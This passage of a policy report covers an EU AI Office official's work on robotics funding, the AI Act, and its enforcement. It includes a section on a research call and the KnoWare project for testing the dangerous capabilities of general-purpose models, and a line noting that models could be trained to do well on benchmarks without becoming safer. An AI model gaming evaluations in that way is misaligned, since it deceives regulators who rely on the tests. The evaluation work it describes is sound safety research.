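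These calls show that the strategy has influenced research funding. It is too early to say whether it has put more robots into factories. The Commission expected the first pipeline to start in 2025 with a project on foundation models for robots. If that project came from the €85 million call, it can't have started on time, because bidding didn't close until October 2025.

### From technology "push" to user "pull"

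The robotics webinar on 27 January 2026 is Huet's clearest public link to the Apply AI Strategy since its adoption. The European Commission listed her as a speaker alongside Szabolcs Szekacs, from its industry department, and Thibaut Jongen of ADRA. The agenda covered recent advances in robotics, uses in manufacturing, the move from pilots to wider deployment, and Commission support, but didn't list who would speak on each topic.

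In its written summary, the European Commission describes a shift from a technology "push" to an end-user "pull". In a pull, a manufacturer first describes a task and developers work towards a robot that can do it, whereas in a push, researchers develop a robot and then look for a user. It is unclear whether Huet used these words, but she had already presented a similar idea in her spring 2025 slides, which emphasized use cases and the problems of particular industries.

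The summary also notes that many robots work well in pilots but don't reach everyday industrial use. A research grant can pay for a pilot without creating a customer. For the "pull" to have much effect, manufacturers would have to help choose the tasks, share the costs and buy robots that pass the tests. ADRA could help with choosing the tasks because it brings users and developers together, but large robot makers and small factories may want quite different things from it.

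### Robotics in Parliament and the industrial AI blueprint

On 2 September 2026, Huet attended a robotics event in the European Parliament organised by euROBIN. The network has 31 core partners and Horizon Europe funding, and it aims to let robots transfer knowledge and skills between machines and tasks. The European Commission's *AI-powered robotics in Europe* (2026) announced demonstrations and a discussion of a "coordinated European initiative". About 170 people came, and researchers and companies showed 15 robotic systems.

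According to IIT, the opening speakers called for more money and a long-term plan. They pointed out that KUKA had passed into Chinese ownership and ABB's robotics business into Japanese ownership. Participants then met behind closed doors to discuss how Europe could build a robotics industry as important as its car industry within 10 to 15 years. Huet's presence shows that she was still involved in the field, but no remark by her is on record to show which of these proposals she supported.

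The same themes came up again at the Apply AI Summit in Brussels on 17 November. The European Commission expected nearly 1,000 people in person and another 2,500 online, according to *Commission hosts Apply AI Summit to boost Europe's AI innovation and uptake*. Sioli, the AI Office's director, told the audience that Europe "cannot afford to stand still" on robotics, as Bracy reported. She said that Europe had long struggled to bring robotics research to market, and called for more research investment, including better access to data, computing and testing facilities. No remarks by Huet at the summit have been found.

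On 30 November, Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI and chairman of Siemens, gave Commission President Ursula von der Leyen a blueprint for the use of AI in industry. It is a non-binding roadmap, according to The News International's *EU unveils 'industrial AI blueprint' to lead global race* (2026), and the Commission is still inviting public comments. Robotics features prominently in it. According to the blueprint, factories in Europe will depend on foreign models and platforms unless Europe has its own physical AI (AI that perceives and acts in the physical world, chiefly through robots).

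Bracy quotes the blueprint's diagnosis that Europe already has the necessary customers, suppliers, researchers and start-ups but needs "a mechanism that connects these parts". The Robotics Catalyst was meant to do much the same. Either it hasn't yet made enough difference, or Snabe wants something larger, perhaps with its own money. Huet's unit would be an obvious source of research funding for such a programme, but there is no sign so far that she helped write the blueprint or has commented on it publicly.

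## How has she described the balance between supporting AI and regulating it?

Huet presents supporting AI and regulating it as two halves of one European policy, but she has said little publicly about how to balance them. Her slides show an "ecosystem of excellence" beside an "ecosystem of trust". The first consists of research grants, laboratory networks, testing sites and innovation hubs, and the second is the AI Act. Her slides since 2024 describe only the first in detail.

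Huet came closest to describing a balance in an October 2021 talk on robotics, where she headed one slide "A balanced approach to AI". She listed a "risk-based and proportionate" approach to regulation under trust, and speeding up the development and use of AI under excellence. The slide summarises the Commission's 2020 white paper, so "balanced" may be the Commission's word rather than hers.

### From risk levels to a single label

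| Talk | Regulation | Support |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Three slides on the proposed AI Act | Research partnership, robotics calls, testing sites |
| May 2022 | Two slides on the proposed AI Act | Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, calls for 2022 |
| GenAI4EU, 2024 or early 2025 | The label "AI Act" in a diagram | Generative AI funding and examples of its use |
| Spring 2025 | The label "AI Act" in a diagram | AI Continent Action Plan, calls for 2025 |

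In 2021, Huet explained what the proposed law would mean for robotics. AI that keeps a product safe would count as high-risk if the product already needed an outside safety check, as some machinery and medical devices do. In May 2022, she described the four risk levels and the requirements for high-risk systems, such as good training data, technical records, human oversight and protection against cyberattacks. A company applying for a grant could see from this which requirements its product would eventually have to meet.

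That detail is missing from the GenAI4EU slides, which appear from their contents to date from between July 2024 and March 2025. Huet includes a slide on the next steps for the ecosystem of excellence but none on the next steps for trust, although the AI Act was already law and its first duties were about to apply. She used almost the same diagram again in spring 2025. In those later slides she discusses the burden of rules, but not the burden of the AI Act. She mentions simpler permits to encourage investment in cloud computing and, under data, a plan to look for "ways to reduce unnecessary bureaucracy".

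The subtitle of the spring 2025 talk, "From Regulation to Investment", could mean that Europe should now put investment first, or that the talk would cover both subjects. Huet uses "from the lab to the market" in the second sense, to describe a range in which both ends matter. The organisers may have suggested the title.

The change probably has more to do with timing than with her audience, because the May 2022 talk was also about funding. In 2022 the law was a new proposal that many applicants had not read. By 2025 it was in force and the AI Office had a separate unit for regulation and compliance, so Huet had less need to explain the law herself. She also had more funding to announce. The slides are good evidence that she changed what she presented, but they don't show that she had come to value regulation less.

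Trust also remained a research topic in her slides. According to the 2022 slides, Horizon Europe would also fund technology "to support the regulatory framework", with bias, transparency and security as examples. The GenAI4EU slides list €15 million for explainable and robust AI, and the spring 2025 slides include the robotics call under the title "Robust and trustworthy" generative AI. Although she had stopped explaining the rules, EU funding in her field still supported work that could help companies follow them.

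Huet doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the risks of general-purpose AI. In her slides, general-purpose AI appears only in the titles of research calls, one of which is the clearest practical link between her two ecosystems.

### The €7 million call for testing AI models

The spring 2025 slides list €7 million for methods of assessing the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. According to the full call text, which Ideal-ist reproduces, projects should help the AI Office evaluate models and enforce the AI Act, and help companies test their own models.

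Applicants could work on one or more of three problems:

- predicting new abilities before a model fully acquires them
- testing for abilities that matter economically or that people could misuse, for example in cyberattacks or to make biological weapons
- explaining what happens inside a model when a new ability appears

Projects must also produce example benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and share them with companies and public authorities. According to the call text, this is because existing tests often miss part of what these models can do.

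The European Commission planned to fund research useful for enforcement before the Office's current units began work on 16 June 2024. A draft work programme from the European Commission (2024), dated 30 May 2024 by its file name, already includes the call. It isn't clear whether the proposal came from Huet's unit.

KnoWare is probably one of the two winning projects. It has 13 partners from nine countries and runs from 2026 to 2029, according to the web page *KnoWare* by SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute that coordinates the project. The other winner is unclear.

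KnoWare's researchers use "prefiguration" to mean the early signs of an ability, such as partial skills. If a new model could carry out several steps of a cyberattack but not a complete one, the researchers would test those steps separately and judge whether slightly more training or better software tools would let the model combine them. The AI Office could then ask the company for its test results, demand access to the model to check them, and require safeguards before the model could carry out a full attack.

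This would work only if dangerous abilities develop gradually. If some appear suddenly, there may be no early signs to find. Companies could also train their models to do well on published benchmarks without making them safer. KnoWare plans to update its tasks and track how quickly models reach the top scores, which should help with that problem.

Timing is a more immediate limit. KnoWare ends three years after the Office gained its full powers, so the Office needs other sources of expertise in the meantime. *EU Policy for General Purpose AI under the AI Act*, Sioli's abstract for a July 2025 research workshop, lists a contract competition on AI safety and a network of evaluators. The European Commission says the competition included work on the safety of AI agents. Technopolis Group, a research consultancy, has announced that the Office chose it to develop ways of assessing models' risks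 to society.

The assessment call accounts for about 4% of the €170 million on Huet's slide. The call for better learning methods, which should make general-purpose AI more capable, has more than four times as much money. This comparison is a poor guide to the Office's total spending on safety because it leaves out the separate contracts. Testing a model can also cost much less than developing one.

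### Sioli's "two sides of the same coin"

Huet's director, Sioli, has spoken much more directly about how supporting AI relates to regulating it. In the August 2025 interview with CSIS, she called innovation policy and trust policy "two sides of the same coin" and said there was no trade-off between innovation and regulation. She argued that businesses and citizens will use AI only if they trust it, so rules that make AI trustworthy also help the companies that sell it.

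These are Sioli's words, and Huet has no comparable statement on record. Huet's diagram fits Sioli's view, but it also fits the view that regulation has drawbacks and is still worth having. The text of her slides doesn't explain how the AI Act would increase the use of AI.

Sioli's argument is plausible for a hospital or bank that wants to know a system is safe before buying it. It is weaker as a general claim, since people also adopt technology they don't fully trust. Her evidence included the 76 expressions of interest in building AI gigafactories, which she took as a sign that companies understood the Act and still wanted to invest. But an expression of interest commits a company to little, and the gigafactories may receive public money.

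Sioli also said that three or four of the Office's six units work on policy and on funding research and innovation. According to ITU's *AI Governance Day*, Juha Heikkilä, a Commission adviser on AI, similarly said in 2024 that the Office's work was much broader than that of other countries' AI safety institutes because it also covered research, innovation and the use of AI. The Office was designed both to support AI and to regulate it, but regulation started from a weaker position.

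### Enforcement since August 2025

The duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to the European Commission. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, those that could affect society on a large scale. Sioli said that providers of models already on the market had until summer 2027 to comply.

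Independent experts drew up a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how companies can meet these duties. More than 25 companies had signed it by late August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies, and Sioli said it should expect more questions.

The Office had to rely on cooperation for the first year. Its full powers began only in August 2026, and four months is too short to judge how firmly it will use them.

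The AI Safety unit also had no head when the duties began. Huet was in post when the Office opened in June 2024, but the safety post stayed vacant until December 2025, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that he had two decades of experience in digital policy. The Office still had no lead scientific adviser at the time.

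Staffing looked better in 2026, when Virkkunen told Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI Safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reported. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of Parliament, had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules after news about Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find serious security flaws in software. The unit has more than a quarter of the Office's staff, so enforcement is clearly a substantial part of the Office's work. We can't compare the staffing of the two sides directly without a similar figure for Huet's unit.

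### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, delayed a different part of the law, the duties for high-risk systems. In slides from April 2025, the European AI Office (2025) still showed the original timetable, with the remaining duties starting in August 2026 and August 2027. The Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for stand-alone systems and by 12 months for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Huet had linked this second group to robotics in 2021. The maker of a surgical robot, for example, may have until August 2028 to comply.

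There were practical reasons for a delay, as well as political pressure. Companies were supposed to use technical standards to show that their systems complied, but Sioli said in August 2025 that some wanted more time because they doubted the standards would be ready. That November, AFP (2025) reported that the Commission was considering changes after technology companies and several member states had raised concerns. According to AFP, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission was still "fully behind the AI Act".

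The Omnibus shows that the EU was willing to ease the burden on companies, but it is weak evidence that promoting AI had undermined the Office's enforcement. Parliament and the member states had to agree to the delay, and national authorities will do much of the enforcement for high-risk systems. The Office's own powers over general-purpose models still began in August 2026.

### Do the rules hold back the companies that the EU funds?

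Some of the strongest complaints about the AI Act have come from robotics, Huet's own field. While the Act was still a draft, robotics executives warned that it would hold back the European industry and harm thousands of small businesses, according to Robotics and Automation News' *Proposed new European laws will cause 'severe damage' to industry*. They wanted the law to cover only essential risks to human rights and to let manufacturers declare their own products compliant.

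The best reply is that Europe has bigger problems than regulation. In a June 2026 speech, Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Parliament who helped steer the Omnibus through, blamed shortages of "compute, capital and energy" and said that Europe had only about 5% of the world's computing capacity (Bracy, 2026, *EU AI sovereignty top of mind during AIGG EU's opening keynote session*). Sioli, who spoke after him, repeated that people need to trust AI before they will use it. Another argument is that one European law is easier to follow than 27 national ones. Magnus Brunner, the European commissioner for internal affairs, also defended the Act's "guardrails" in an interview with Axios (*Inside Europe's AI playbook*, 2026).

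McNamara's reply is convincing for the largest models, which need huge amounts of computing power and money. It is less convincing for a small robot maker, which may not need a supercomputer but must pay for documentation and safety checks. Sioli estimates that the Act leaves 90% of the AI market unregulated, but that won't help a company whose product is in the other 10%.

The Act also exempts research and development, so the projects that Huet's unit supports can do much of their work before the main costs arise, when a company tries to sell the result. European robotics has often struggled at that stage too, and research grants alone can't solve the problem. Clear standards and affordable testing would help more, and the EU's testing facilities already offer part of this.

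### Does promoting AI weaken enforcement?

The opposite concern is that the office may be too lenient with the companies it supports because it wants European AI to succeed. EUROPA, the winner of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, is the clearest example. The Commission chose the consortium and promised it computing time, and will have to supervise its model once it reaches the market. Strict enforcement could embarrass the officials who backed the project, but leniency would be unfair to its competitors.

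Huet's unit is separate from those that handle risks and investigations, which provides some protection against conflicts of interest. Most providers of the most capable models are also American, so the Office has no European project of its own to protect when it investigates them. However, all the units share a director and ultimately answer to Virkkunen, whose job is to promote Europe's technological sovereignty.

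A stronger safeguard is the Scientific Panel, for which the European Commission has recruited 60 independent specialists to advise on the risks of general-purpose models. Panel members can't work for a provider or have a contract with one, and their declarations of interest are public, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. If they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk, they can send the Office a formal alert, and the Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. This makes it harder to ignore a problem quietly, although the Commission still makes the final decision.

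Having both jobs in one office also has advantages. Researchers who develop AI can help regulators understand it, as the assessment call is meant to do, and regulators can tell research funders which tests they lack. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, have worked together on how to get useful information from risk tests without overburdening companies, according to the Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026). A completely separate regulator would be more independent but would have to build or buy much of this expertise.

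So far, the evidence suggests slow preparation more than favouritism. The long vacancy in the AI Safety unit left enforcement without a leader during an important period, but nothing suggests that the Office kept the post empty to protect companies. A better test will come when a model built with EU support raises a serious safety concern, especially if fixing the problem would delay the release.
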